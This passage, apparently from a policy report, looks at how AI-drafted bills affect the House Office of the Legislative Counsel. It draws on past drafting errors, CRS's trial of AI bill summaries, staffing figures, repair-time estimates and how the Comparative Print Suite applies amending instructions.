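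Hardly anyone defended the result. Republicans on the Senate Finance Committee wrote that a correction was "necessary to reflect the legislative intent", in a letter quoted in Tax Notes' *Finance Committee Republicans Clarify Intent of 3 TCJA Sections*. York's *New Letter Says the “Retail Glitch” is Discouraging Business Investment* reported that more than 100 retailers, restaurants and associations asked Congress to act. In January 2019 Representative Kevin Brady released a draft bill of technical corrections. The Congressional Research Service's *“Technical Corrections” and Other Revisions to the 2017 Tax Revision (P.L. 115-97)* notes that "technical corrections" has no formal definition, but some people use the term for uncontroversial changes that bring a law into line with Congress's original intent.

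The retail glitch seems to fit that description well, and it still took more than two years to fix. The IRS said only Congress could change the wording. The NYSSCPA, a society of New York accountants, says that only Congress had had the power to alter these periods since 1988. According to Accounting Today, Democrats wanted something in return for fixing a law that had passed without their support.

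The correction finally became law on 27 March 2020 as section 2307 of the CARES Act, the coronavirus emergency package (Bloomberg Tax, *Correcting the Retail Glitch*). It applied retroactively, so the IRS had to publish a procedure for businesses to change the depreciation they had already claimed (*Internal Revenue Bulletin*, 2020).

### "Established by the State"

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned a tax credit and the definition of "State". The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created online marketplaces for health insurance, called exchanges. Each state could set one up, and the federal government would do it for states that didn't. The Act also gave people tax credits towards their premiums, but the formula counted only insurance bought through "an Exchange established by the State". The Act defined "State" as each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, a definition that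 doesn't include the federal government.

By 2015, 34 states had left their exchanges to the federal government. Four residents of one of those states, Virginia, argued that nobody there could receive the credits. They didn't want to buy insurance, and without a credit it would have cost more than 8 percent of their income, exempting them from the Act's requirement to have it. Two federal appeals courts ruled on the phrase on the same day in 2014. One found it ambiguous and accepted the government's reading, and the other found that it clearly ruled out credits on federal exchanges.

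In *King v. Burwell* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the government by 6–3. Chief Justice John Roberts conceded that the challengers had strong plain-meaning arguments, but found that the rest of the Act made the phrase ambiguous. For example, exchanges had to offer plans to "qualified individuals", which the Act defined as people living in the state "that established the Exchange". Under a literal reading, a federal exchange would have had no eligible customers. The Act also required every exchange to tell people about the tax credits, a requirement that would have been pointless if only some exchanges had them.

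Roberts then asked which reading would let the law work. The Act required insurers to accept everyone, whatever their health, and used the credits and the insurance requirement to bring healthy people into the market. In 1993 Washington State had imposed the same rule on insurers without the credits or the insurance requirement. Within three years, premiums had risen by 78 percent and enrolment had fallen by 25 percent. Of the state's 19 private insurers, 17 had left by 1999. Roberts thought it implausible that Congress had meant to risk this in every state with a federal exchange.

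Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in dissent that "words no longer have meaning" if an exchange that a state did not establish counts as established by the state (quoted in The Health Care Blog, 2015). The argument had lasted more than five years since the Act passed, with billions of dollars a year at stake, and three justices would have decided the case the other way.

### How far courts will correct a mistake

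Judges will correct a mistake if both the mistake and the right reading are obvious. In 1993 the Supreme Court effectively changed the punctuation of a 1916 law because its true meaning was "clear beyond question". In 2001 it treated a nonsensical cross-reference as a drafting mistake that Congress had failed to delete. Killion's guide covers both cases, along with the general presumption that Congress means what it says. Courts won't rewrite a law just because it is imprecise or contains a loophole.

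The majority in *King* held that the words could have either meaning when read with the rest of the Act. This went further than correcting a typing error, but the majority didn't claim a power to replace bad wording. Scalia thought a court could set the wording aside only if it produced an absurd result, so different judges could treat the same mistake differently.

Courts have less room to interpret a term when Congress has defined it. Killion gives the example of *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), about a financial law that protected "whistleblowers" from retaliation. The law defined a whistleblower as someone who reports a violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The employee had reported suspected violations to senior managers but not to the commission. An appeals court held that the law protected him anyway, but the Supreme Court reversed, saying that courts must follow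 an explicit definition even when it differs from the word's ordinary meaning.

That decision suggests that a court would probably enforce a definition of "State" limited to the 50 states, even if the bill's sponsor told reporters that it was meant to cover everyone. The same is probably true of a credit that someone forgot to make refundable, because a nonrefundable credit makes sense and the tax code contains others. Courts are therefore best at repairing the mistakes that are also easiest for other people to spot, such as a reference to a subsection that doesn't exist.

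### People make the same mistakes

TaxProf Blog replies to Ballou that these nuances confused congressional staff long before generative AI. The two cases support this, since people wrote the 2017 tax law and the Affordable Care Act, and professional drafters almost certainly worked on both. No bill that either chamber has voted on is known to be wholly AI-written, so there is no comparable failure to attribute to a chatbot. It would be unfair to expect chatbots to avoid every mistake, such as forgetting the District of Columbia, when human drafters do not.

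But the cases also show how such mistakes happen. In *King*, Roberts blamed the Affordable Care Act's "inartful drafting" partly on the way Congress passed it, writing key parts behind closed doors and limiting debate and amendment. The Act has three sections numbered 1563. Mistakes survive when text becomes law faster than people can review it. Chatbots make text much faster to produce, which is a reason to review AI-drafted text at least as carefully as a rushed human draft.

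The reply also depends on who would otherwise have drafted the bill. If a charity's lawyer would have, it is reasonable to compare the chatbot with that lawyer. But if the staffer would have sent the office two sentences, an attorney there would have asked whom the programme was for and then written the definition. The chatbot then has to do as well as the attorney, which is much harder than doing as well as the staffer.

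Even if a chatbot makes mistakes less often than people do, the office could have more of them to find. Suppose people get one definition in 20 wrong and a chatbot gets one in 30 wrong, but congressional offices using chatbots send in twice as many definitions. For every 100 definitions with five mistakes that the office used to receive, it would now receive 200 with six or seven. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones. Many congressional offices also use the same few chatbots, so the same bad definition could turn up in dozens of unrelated bills, though attorneys could then more easily learn to look for it.

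The mistakes also differ in what people can prove about them after they become law. Businesses could point to a conference report that promised 15 years, and the government could point to a whole Act that made little sense without the tax credits. If a chatbot limited a fire grant to the 50 states and nobody noticed, the District's lawyers might find no record that any member had intended to include it. A staffer who copies a definition from an old bill without thinking can cause the same problem, but the old definition had an author who may have left an explanation of why it excluded the District.

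## How accurate AI is on legislative text when tested

In the closest official test of AI on American bills, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) had six AI products summarise about 1,000 bills. Fewer than 3 percent of the summaries were good enough to publish. However, the products probably dated from 2024 or earlier, and the test did not include drafting.

### The trial of bill summaries

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) writes the bill summaries on Congress.gov, the public website for federal legislation. *Mix and Match*, an article in the newsletter First Branch Forecast, reports that twelve analysts do this work and can't keep up, so thousands of bills get a summary late or not at all. In October 2023, the Committee on House Administration's *Flash Report* listed an experiment at the Library of Congress, CRS's parent agency, to generate summaries by computer.

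Robert Newlen, then CRS's interim director, told a House hearing in March 2024 that five models were in development and that he hoped to use them soon, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024). That July, the Committee on House Administration (2024) reported that the Library was testing both fully automated methods and ones that kept a person involved, but that many of the experiments needed further work on quality.

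CRS director Karen Donfried described the results at a hearing on 25 June 2026. CRS employees had reviewed 3,000 summaries for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. First Branch Forecast reports that 3 percent passed, and FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that less than 3 percent did, so at most about 90 summaries passed. The Committee on House Administration's published excerpts of the hearing include an exchange about the six unsuccessful models, but not the percentage.

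Donfried told members she was not confident in AI's accuracy and would prefer them to bring their questions to CRS. She was also asking for $1.6 million a year for AI staff and more specialised models. Low scores for the existing products supported that request, though nothing suggests that she misreported them.

### Which products CRS tested

Donfried doesn't appear to have named the six products, and accounts of the hearing differ on when CRS tested them. FedScoop and Legis1, a site that covers Congress, describe two years of testing. First Branch Forecast reports that Donfried's written testimony put the testing in fiscal year 2024, which ran from October 2023 to September 2024. The fiscal year 2024 date seems more likely, because it fits what the Library was telling Congress at the time.

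CRS also used the free versions. For most of that fiscal year, free ChatGPT users got GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, while subscribers could use the much better GPT-4. If ChatGPT was one of the six, CRS may have tested a model already well behind the best available. Representative Julie Johnson took the results as a warning against a "false sense of security" about AI's accuracy. The warning is reasonable, but a test of free chatbots from 2024 is weak evidence about what a staffer can get from Claude or ChatGPT in December 2026.

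The combined pass rate could also hide large differences between the six products. CRS had 3,000 summaries to review, about half as many as if every product had summarised every bill. If each product wrote 500 and one of them wrote all 90 that passed, that product's pass rate was 18 percent and the other five scored zero. CRS would then have had one weak but perhaps improvable tool.

It would also help to know what CRS asked the products to do and whether it gave them the existing law along with each bill. First Branch Forecast similarly complains about the missing details and raises the question of whether newer tools would do better.

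### What a 3 percent pass rate means

A summary passed only if CRS could publish it, so a summary with one wrong sentence could fail just like one that was complete nonsense. This makes the pass rate very sensitive to small differences in accuracy.

A chatbot could fail CRS's test almost every time even if most of what it wrote was correct, and a better model might do far better on the same test. Suppose a summary makes 20 statements about a bill and mistakes fall at random. If a chatbot gets each statement right 84 percent of the time, only about 3 percent of its summaries will be free of mistakes. At 98 percent accuracy, about 67 percent will be. These numbers are invented, and real mistakes tend to cluster in difficult bills.

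The reported results also lack a human comparison. Analysts' first drafts might need changes before publication too, so a fair test would mix them with the AI drafts without telling reviewers which were which. CRS may have done this, but the accounts of the hearing don't mention it.

Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* compared AI summaries with human ones, using tools that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. The testers ran six prompts five times each on every tool. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the human-written short summaries, and the AI versions contained more facts and almost no invented ones. The long AI summaries were "surprisingly poor". The documents weren't bills, and the task didn't include explaining how a bill would change a law. Still, the test suggests that the Congressional Research Service's results would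 depend a good deal on the length of summary it wanted.

### Why summarising a bill differs from drafting one

Donfried told the committee that bill summaries are harder to write than they look, because they have to explain how a bill would change existing law as well as what the bill does. For example, a bill's whole text might be that section 12(b) of a fire safety law "is amended by striking '2026' and inserting '2031'". A chatbot that sees only the bill can report that it changes a date, but to write a useful summary, it has to look up section 12(b) and find that the date is when grants to volunteer fire departments end.

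Like the summariser, whoever drafts that bill needs to look up section 12(b), but the drafter has to quote the existing text exactly, whereas the summariser can paraphrase it. The drafter also needs to know that the member wants five more years, not three, and whether another section sets a spending limit that expires in 2026 as well. Errors in a draft are more serious because they can change the law, whereas a bad summary may mislead people about a bill.

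In other ways, drafting is easier for a machine than summarising. A summariser has to decide which parts of a 300-page bill matter and describe them in a way that neither party would call slanted. An amending instruction either fits the existing text or doesn't, and the Comparative Print Suite can often show whether it does.

The 3 percent figure therefore doesn't show what share of bills a chatbot can draft properly. For drafting, summaries that failed because the products misunderstood existing law would be much more worrying than summaries that failed because they were rambling or one-sided. The accounts of the hearing don't break down the failures by standard.

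*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tested how well commercial models could write the official explanation of why a law should change. It used 15 changes to Romanian law, covering employment, crime and administrative procedure. For each change, the researchers gave the models the name of the law, the amendments article by article, a table comparing the old and new versions, and a summary of what was new. Because the models already had the comparison, the test separated explaining a change from finding out what the old law said.

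The grading is less useful for judging drafts. Another language model compared the meaning of each explanation with that of the official one, and a program measured how similar the wording was. A correct explanation could score badly because it gave different reasons from the government's. A faulty bill could score well because it matched a good one almost word for word, even if it wrongly cited section 1862 instead of 1861. Fifteen laws are also too few to show how often rare mistakes occur.

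### Research on legal drafting

George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (2026) came closer to testing drafting. It describes an experiment in which the university's centre for government contracting explored whether ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, could help with legislative research and drafting. The experiment focused on the FoRGED Act, Senator Roger Wicker's large bill to overhaul Defense Department purchasing.

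A real, complicated federal bill is a much better test than an invented one. But the FoRGED Act was already public, so the chatbots may have learned from the bill or from commentary on it. A staffer who wants a new programme for fire departments has no finished bill for a chatbot to imitate.

Most other research on AI and legal drafting concerns private documents rather than statutes. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of how language models perform across academic subjects, reports that models draft more accurately and consistently when developers train them further on legal material or have them look up relevant documents first. Its examples are mainly contracts. In one, a model helped lawyers write and refine clauses. In another, software checked a draft contract for contradictions with a standard template.

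Looking things up probably helps with statutes too, where outdated or half-remembered provisions often cause mistakes. The quality of the drafting may not carry over as well from contracts. The parties to a contract can usually start from a template and define their own terms, but a bill that amends Medicare has to fit into decades of existing text, some of it badly written, that the drafter can't rewrite for convenience.

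Older studies require even more caution. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), experts rated consumer complaints, the documents that begin a customer's legal case against a business. ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini and Llama 2 received average ratings of roughly 3.2 to 3.6, while Claude 3 and human lawyers received higher ones. The evaluators particularly praised the humans' attention to detail.

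The difference between Claude 3 and the other models is a good reason not to treat all AI products as equally accurate. But the paper, published in 2025, tested models from 2022 to 2024 that hardly anyone still uses, so it is more useful as history than as a guide to choosing a chatbot today. A complaint also succeeds partly by being persuasive, which a statute doesn't need to be.

### Whether AI can draft a law worth enacting

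Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute told Politico that AI can't draft legislation fit to enact. *The Death of the Legal Author*, a September 2026 paper on legal theory, takes a milder view. It describes commercial models as "currently limited" at drafting law but calls their work on private legal documents impressive. It also discusses research showing that GPT-4 could meet the bar exam standard for human lawyers in nearly every US jurisdiction. The paper's view is easier to defend than Schuman's, but both are expert opinions rather than measurements.

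Schuman's claim is probably false if read literally. If a staffer gives a current chatbot the fire safety law and asks it to extend the grants from 2026 to 2031, the chatbot can very likely write the one sentence needed. Congress passes many extensions of this kind. The claim is more plausible for long bills, which, like long summaries, are harder to get completely right. A model that got 99 percent of amending instructions right would have about a 40 percent chance of making at least one mistake in a bill with 50 of them. At 99.9 percent, the chance would fall to about 5 percent. Human drafters are also more likely to make a mistake in a longer bill, which is one reason other people review their drafts.

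A lot also depends on what Schuman means by drafting. If it includes working out what a member wants, a chatbot given a one-line prompt will usually fail, as would an attorney who couldn't ask questions. If a staffer has already settled who qualifies, which agency is in charge and where the money comes from, the chatbot's task is much narrower. It is also more likely to succeed if the staffer attaches the current text of the law. More than 400 House staff can now upload a draft to the advanced edition of the Comparative Print Suite, according to the Clerk of the House (2026). This lets them catch some incorrect amending instructions before the draft reaches the Office of the Legislative Counsel.

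Schuman may have considered all this and given Politico the short version. First Branch Forecast appears to come from Schuman's own institute, which calls itself AGI, since the newsletter describes the letter AGI (2026) sent to the committee before the CRS hearing as its own. The newsletter's question about newer models suggests that people there don't consider the 2024 results on summaries final. It would be odd to be open-minded about summaries but certain about bills, since people have measured much less about bills.

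Nobody has published a test of current leading models on the office's own work. Such a test would give a model a real request and current law, and drafting attorneys would grade the resulting bill. The office is evaluating Copilot, but Burke described the aim as saving time on tasks such as legal research. A public test would be harder for the office than it was for CRS because members' unfinished proposals are confidential. CRS could put introduced bills into free chatbots because those bills were already public.

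CRS has turned to narrower uses of AI. Donfried's written testimony lists seven ways to use it in producing summaries. One is to identify bills about to reach the House or Senate floor, so that analysts can summarize those first. CRS also has a Text Analysis Program, available to House staff too, that finds similar passages in different bills. First Branch Forecast, often critical of CRS, calls the latest version very sophisticated. The program would probably help a drafter more than a mediocre summary would, because it could lead them to an earlier bill on the same subject.

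CRS planned a new 12-month comparison of ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Copilot for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. If it lasts the full year, results are unlikely before autumn 2027, and the companies will almost certainly have replaced some of the models by then. CRS could make the results much more useful by publishing the name and date of each model, the instructions it received and the reasons its answers failed.

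## Why repairing a draft can take longer than writing one

Burke testified in April 2025 that requests in the first 60 days of the 119th Congress were up 72 percent from the same period of the 118th, from 3,271 to 5,623. Over the first 13 months, they were up only 5.7 percent, from 21,979 to 23,239, according to The Next Web's account of Burke's March 2026 testimony. The increase over the previous Congress had shrunk from 2,352 requests to 1,260.

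Neither figure isolates the effect of AI. Unpassed bills expire at the end of each Congress, so members ask the office to update many old bills at the start of the next one. The 118th Congress also started unusually slowly, because the House couldn't swear in its members until it elected a Speaker on 7 January 2023. Chatbots may have added to the rush in early 2025, but they wouldn't explain why it faded.

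Nearly four-fifths of the growth in bills introduced between the 114th Congress (2015–2016) and the 118th happened before chatbots could have had much to do with it. Members introduced 6,536 bills in the 114th and 9,709 in the 117th, which ended about a month after ChatGPT came out. They introduced 10,564 in the 118th.

A 2024 Supreme Court ruling has also given Congress more reason to spell out what an agency may do. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended a forty-year practice in which federal courts often accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law. A more detailed bill takes longer to write but still counts as one request. Roll Call's *Congressional agencies look for boost amid government downsizing* (2025) quotes Burke telling House appropriators that the ruling adds to the workload "to the extent bills need to be drafted in greater detail". Stockwell (2026), president of the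 Bipartisan Policy Center's advocacy affiliate, BPC Action, used the ruling in *FY2027 Appropriations Priorities* to argue for more funding for the office.

Most of the office's drafts do not advance far. In the 118th Congress, the office prepared 30,494 bills, while members introduced 10,564. Hugh Halpern, then head of the Government Publishing Office, which prints bills for Congress, told a House roundtable in March 2025 that nine out of ten introduced measures see no further action. If that is true of House bills, the office prepared about 29 bills for each one that advanced past introduction, though text from a stalled bill can end up in another bill. The attorneys also prepared 21,484 amendments, 46 percent more than in the 114th Congress.

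### More attorneys with less experience

Burke's 2025 figures show that hiring has roughly kept pace with the number of bills. The last column shows the number of bills introduced in each Congress divided by the number of attorneys in that Congress's second year.

| Congress | Attorneys | Average experience | Bills introduced | Bills per attorney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–2018) | 47 | 15.5 years | 7,401 | 157 |
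| 116th (2019–2020) | 53 | 12.8 years | 9,067 | 171 |
| 117th (2021–2022) | 59 | 12.3 years | 9,709 | 165 |
| 118th (2023–2024) | 68 | 11.4 years | 10,564 | 155 |

The office had 73 attorneys in April 2025. The Next Web reports 78 attorneys and 23 support staff for the first session of the 119th Congress. It also reports that the number of attorneys has grown 59 percent since the 116th Congress. That figure fits the table only if the comparison starts in the first year of the 116th, when the office may have had about 49 attorneys.

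The office received 23,239 requests in the first 13 months of this Congress, or about 298 for each of its 78 attorneys. In the same part of the 118th Congress, it received at least 323 per attorney, assuming it had no more than the 68 attorneys it had later. So each attorney seems to be getting fewer requests than in 2023. If the attorneys are under more strain, either the requests are taking longer or something else is using up their time.

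Inexperience among the office's attorneys is one likely reason. In 2018, 40 percent of them (about 19) had less than ten years of service and 19 percent (about nine) had 30 years or more. By April 2025, 56 percent (about 41) had less than ten years and 9 percent (about seven) had 30 or more. The share with less than ten years has since reached 58 percent.

The experts who draft in a difficult area also have to train new colleagues in it, which Burke calls a "training bottleneck". Burke gave an example at the March 2025 roundtable (Committee on House Administration, *Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation*, 2025). For the previous year, three attorneys had drafted all the legislation on Medicare, Medicaid and health insurance for the House's 435 members. Burke had just assigned a fourth and planned to add a fifth in July. The team knew it needed them, but training in health finance can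 take years, and every hour of it reduces the time left for drafting.

A flawed Medicare draft needs the attention of the same few people. A new attorney can check that a cited section exists, but may not know that Congress tried a similar definition ten years ago and had to correct it. When a team is overloaded, attorneys from other teams often volunteer to help, but they know less about that team's area of law.

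### Why text from outside the House is hard to use

At the roundtable, Representative Joe Morelle asked why the number of amendments to the annual defence bill had grown so fast. Burke suggested that part of the reason might be text from outside groups, which the House gets "a lot" of. Requests based on this text sound simple because the text already exists, but Burke called them some of the hardest the office receives. An attorney has to understand the wording, which can mean having to "reverse-engineer some lobbyist's text", and then check that it carries out the member's policy as well as the outside group's.

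Burke said in passing that they were "sort of afraid" AI would make this worse if the office suddenly received "30,000 drafts from AI". That would be roughly one AI draft for each of the 30,494 bills the office prepared in the 118th Congress, though Burke was not making a forecast.

Burke returned to the subject a year later in written testimony. The House Appropriations Committee's *Budget Hearing* (2026) lists Burke as a witness on 17 March 2026. According to The Next Web, Burke expected AI to add to the workload and wrote that text from outside entities, human or computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise.

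Burke's statement is the best official support for the anonymous adviser's claim to Politico that repairing a draft takes longer than writing one from scratch. But The Next Web's paraphrase doesn't specify what the longer time is compared with. The statement also covers lobbyists' drafts as well as chatbots', and doesn't suggest that chatbots' drafts are worse. AI could still add a lot of work if it means that more of the office's requests arrive with text already drafted.

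### How an attorney repairs a draft

Suppose a staffer forwards the health finance team the twelve-page bill on Medicare coverage of a blood test from the patients' charity. In a one-line message, the staffer asks the office to get it ready for introduction.

The attorney has to work out what the bill is for. When the request is a two-sentence email, the attorney can ask questions, but a twelve-page draft means reading every page and trying to separate the choices someone made from the ones the chatbot made. The bill might cover the test once a year for patients over 50, set a minimum payment of $400 and require a report to Congress every two years. The charity may have argued for months about the age limit, copied the payment from a price list and never noticed the reporting requirement.

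Working out a bill's purpose from its text is probably easier when a lobbyist drafted it than when a chatbot did. If a lobbyist's bill covers only laboratories with an unusual certificate, an experienced attorney may guess that a client holds the certificate. If a chatbot added the same limit for no reason, the attorney could spend an hour trying to find its purpose.

Checking citations is more predictable. If a draft has 30 citations and each takes four minutes to check, the attorney needs two hours. Correct citations take about as long as wrong ones, since the attorney doesn't know which are which until they are checked. Attorneys also check citations when they write a bill themselves, but they usually have the relevant law open already and cite only what the bill needs. The Comparative Print Suite is probably less help with a cross-reference inside new text than with an amending instruction,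 because the software can insert a wrong reference as easily as a right one.

The attorney then has to find conflicts with provisions that the draft doesn't mention. Section 1862 of the Social Security Act generally bars Medicare from paying for services that aren't needed to diagnose or treat an illness. If the blood test is for people with no symptoms, adding it to the list of covered services in section 1861 probably isn't enough. The bill should also change section 1862, or patients could still have to pay for the test even if the charity drafted the change to section 1861 correctly.

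Burke made a similar point about old bills that members reintroduce. Representative Stephanie Bice, who chaired the roundtable, suggested that attorneys wouldn't need to review such a bill if an AI model found that the relevant law hadn't changed since the last Congress. Burke replied that the bill's amendments might still fit the existing text, but the bill could be pointless because Congress had just created a similar programme elsewhere. The same is true of a chatbot's draft copied from an older bill.

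The attorney will now have questions that the staffer may not be able to answer, such as why the draft uses the age of 50. The staffer asks the charity, whose policy director asks the chatbot and is told that 50 is a common age for starting screening. That answer doesn't show that anyone chose 50 for that reason, even if it sounds plausible. The exchange might take only 20 minutes of the attorney's time, but it is spread over a week, so the attorney has to put the bill aside and later remember where things stood.

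The staffer might also reply, "Let's keep it." The age limit then becomes the member's policy, although the member may never have heard of it. The attorney can warn that the limit excludes younger Medicare patients, many of whom qualify because of a disability, but can't refuse to draft it.

Once the attorney has corrected the draft, the staffer will want to know why it looks so different. If the attorney had written the bill from an email, the staffer would have no earlier draft to compare it with. Here, the attorney has perhaps cut eight of the twelve pages, and the staffer has to justify each cut to a charity that thought its bill was finished. The attorney might have to explain that the findings about the disease have no legal effect, that existing law already requires a similar report, and that the definition of "laboratory" contradicts Medicare's. Burke says the office loves explaining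 bills to staff, but it takes time, and a staffer can easily paste the attorney's version into a chatbot and send back 15 more questions.

These steps also tend to repeat. If the charity drops the age limit, the attorney may have to revise the definition of an eligible patient, the payment rule and the effective date, and then check them again.

The attorney can't easily throw the draft away either. The charity may already have shown the wording to other members, or its lawyers may have negotiated one paragraph with a hospital association while a chatbot wrote the rest. Even if the attorney starts again, the staffer may still ask what happened to a provision in the original draft.

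### When the deadline leaves no time for repair

Near a deadline, an attorney may not have time for all of these steps. Three years before ChatGPT was released, Legislative Counsel E. Wade Ballou, Jr. told appropriators that deadlines set by the Rules Committee and the House floor were "increasingly making it very difficult" for attorneys to review proposed language adequately (*Statement of E. Wade Ballou, Jr., Legislative Counsel*, 2019). The office then had 16 subject teams and was hiring recently retired attorneys to help when needed.

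The annual defence bill shows this pressure most clearly. Members filed more than 1,387 amendments to the 2025 version with the Rules Committee, and the House adopted 338. The bill grew from 1,008 pages to 1,484. Burke described the work as an emergency in which the whole office helps, including people who know nothing about defence law. The office asks clients to name their top ten or twenty amendments so it can focus on those most likely to succeed.

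An attorney from the tax team who has 40 minutes for a defence amendment can't spend two more hours repairing a chatbot's draft. The attorney will probably fix the obvious problems and move on. In that situation, a poor draft is more likely to reduce accuracy than to add time, and a count of hours won't show the lost accuracy.

### A rough estimate of the time

Without published hours, assumed figures can at least give a sense of scale. If a fifth of the 23,239 requests in the first 13 months of this Congress came with AI-drafted text, and each of those took two extra hours as a result, about 4,650 requests would have added 9,300 hours of work. At 1,860 hours a year per attorney, that is five attorney-years.

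The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table gives the extra work in attorney-years over the same 13 months.

| Share of requests with AI-drafted text | 1 extra hour each | 2 extra hours each | 4 extra hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 20 percent | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 percent | 6.2 | 12.5 | 25.0 |

Five attorney-years would be about 6 percent of the time that 78 attorneys work in 13 months, and the recorded increase in requests was 5.7 percent. If the assumptions are about right, AI-drafted text added as much work as all the extra requests, and none of it would appear in the office's published figures. Burke requested $18.4 million for fiscal year 2026 and projected a staff of 109. Personnel make up 93 percent of the office's expenses, or roughly $157,000 per employee. At that rate, the extra work would cost nearly $800,000, and probably more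 because attorneys are likely to earn more than support staff.

In the bottom right corner of the table, AI-drafted text takes up 25 attorney-years, or nearly a third of the office's time. The office would surely have mentioned a problem that large more prominently in its March 2026 testimony. In the top left corner, one more attorney would solve the problem. The officials who spoke to Politico described something worse, but they spoke in August, after the 13 months had ended, and AI use may have grown a lot by then.

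The extra hours in this calculation are an average, so drafts that save time would offset some of the ones that cost it.

### When an AI draft saves time

An AI draft is most likely to help when the attorney can keep most of it. Suppose a bill needs 30 provisions and an attorney takes 15 minutes to write each one, or seven and a half hours in total. Checking a chatbot's draft of the same bill takes 10 minutes per provision, or five hours, plus the time to rewrite the provisions that fail.

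If all 30 provisions pass, the draft saves two and a half hours. If 20 pass, the attorney spends two and a half hours rewriting the other ten, and the draft saves no time. If only 15 pass, the job takes eight hours and 45 minutes, longer than writing the bill from scratch. In general, repair is quicker only if the share of provisions that pass is greater than the checking time divided by the writing time, which is two-thirds in this example.

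This simplification leaves out the questions and explanations, so the real threshold is probably higher. But an attorney who sees that the first five provisions are all wrong can suggest starting again, which limits the time lost. Experts may also gain less than beginners. If an expert can write a provision in 11 minutes and still needs 10 to check one, more than 90 percent of the provisions have to pass for the draft to save time. The threshold is lower for an expert who also checks quickly.

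Some AI drafts should pass review easily. An attorney can check a one-sentence extension of an existing programme against the statute in a few minutes. Burke says the office tends to produce simple reintroductions "pretty fast". A draft in which a chatbot has updated the dates in one of the office's own recent bills should be just as easy to handle, if the law hasn't changed.

A longer draft can help too if the staffer has worked out what the bill should do. Suppose the staffer had met the charity, decided with the member that there should be no age limit, given the chatbot the current text of the Social Security Act and read the result closely. The attorney would still need to check the law, but would find the answers to most questions in the email. A staffer could also use a chatbot to prepare those answers and send them without a draft bill. That might save the most time, because the attorney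 would learn what the member wants without repairing anything.

Staffers can also send a draft as an illustration and tell the attorney to ignore the wording. The attorney can then read it for ideas in ten minutes and write the bill in the usual way.

### Other queues for human review

The Government Publishing Office (GPO) has a similar problem later in the process. Halpern told the March 2025 roundtable that GPO had processed nearly 23,000 House and Senate measures in the previous Congress with about as many proofreaders as during the pandemic, because training them takes so long. Its backlog exceeded 1,000 measures in nine of the first twelve weeks of the 119th Congress, with around 300 more arriving each week. Part of the processing takes the same time for a six-page bill as for a 60-page one, so GPO is strained most by a larger number of bills, while longer and harder bills are the greater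 concern for the drafting attorneys.

AI has also made it easier to submit work in other fields, but people still have to check it. The Next Web mentions someone who reported 55 software vulnerabilities within days, 54 of which AI had invented.

People also review AI-written code, but programmers can often run automatic tests on a change within minutes and undo it the next day if it fails. If the attorneys miss a mistaken age limit and the blood test bill becomes law, Congress has to pass another Act to remove the limit.

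## What the office and the House can do about it

A bad citation is easiest to fix before a staffer emails the draft to the office. The House's Comparative Print Suite can already find some of these mistakes, but only a few hundred staff outside the office can run their own drafts through it. It also can't check whether a correctly written amendment does what the member wanted. Most other measures would give the attorneys more time or get clients to send something easier to work with.

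### How the Comparative Print Suite reads a bill

The Suite automates the comparisons with existing law that House rules require committees to produce. For large bills, committee experts used to spend weeks applying thousands of amendments by hand. Roll Call's *Confused by Congress bills maybe AI can help* (2019) reported that the office's attorneys had an early version whose results they had to check themselves. The House began releasing the Suite to members and staff in October 2022.

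Suppose a staffer uploads a draft under which section 12(b) of a fire safety law "is amended by striking '2026' and inserting '2031'". The software's builders, Mador-Haim and Hershowitz (2023), in *Executing United States Bills into Law*, describe how it would handle this instruction:

1. It searches the draft for phrases such as "is amended".
2. It treats the words before that phrase as the address of a provision and the words after it as the change. It translates both into a formal language that a computer can carry out.
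3. It fetches section 12(b) from a database of federal law, as the section stood on the bill's date.
4. It replaces "2026" with "2031" and saves the result as a separate version, so the stored law stays the same.

According to the House Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Project*, the Suite shows the user the current law with the proposed changes marked, a list of the bill's amending instructions, and any warnings. It also produces the comparison as a PDF.

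The Suite, which people call an AI tool, applies fixed rules instead of predicting likely words as a chatbot does, so it shouldn't produce a section that doesn't exist. Its builders studied 284,094 amending phrases and found that 130 words covered 97.3 percent of them. They gave each word one or more fixed roles. "Before", for example, can mark the place for new text or identify which "and" to strike, as in "striking 'and' before 'the plan'".

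When an instruction doesn't fit the text it amends, the software reports a problem. For example, if an instruction replaces "2026" in section 12(b) and "2026" appears there twice, the user gets a warning or an error, because a drafter who wanted to change both would normally write "each place it appears". A chatbot might change the first one without warning the user. The House wanted software that would be precise whenever it succeeded, according to slides by the U.S. House of Representatives (2021).

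Hershowitz, who co-wrote the paper, told Politico that the Suite has "no hallucinations". That seems right, but it doesn't mean the Suite can handle every bill. Its builders ran it on the bills of the 117th Congress (2021–2022), nearly all of which were written before ChatGPT's release.

| Result | Amendments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 134,254 | 69.2% |
| Software couldn't interpret the wording | 10,670 | 5.5% |
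| Software couldn't find the cited provision | 23,976 | 12.3% |
| Instruction didn't fit the text of the provision | 21,905 | 11.3% |

The paper doesn't explain the remaining 1.7 percent. When the software couldn't find a provision, the usual reason was a gap in the database, and some of the instructions that didn't fit failed because of faulty data. An error is therefore a reason to recheck the instruction, but it doesn't prove the drafter made a mistake. The House has refined the software since, so it may do better now. The paper also doesn't report how many completed amendments a person checked.

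Finding the right text is hard partly because federal law has no single effective date. Kirsten Gullickson, who led the project in the Clerk's office, notes that some provisions take effect only if a condition is met.

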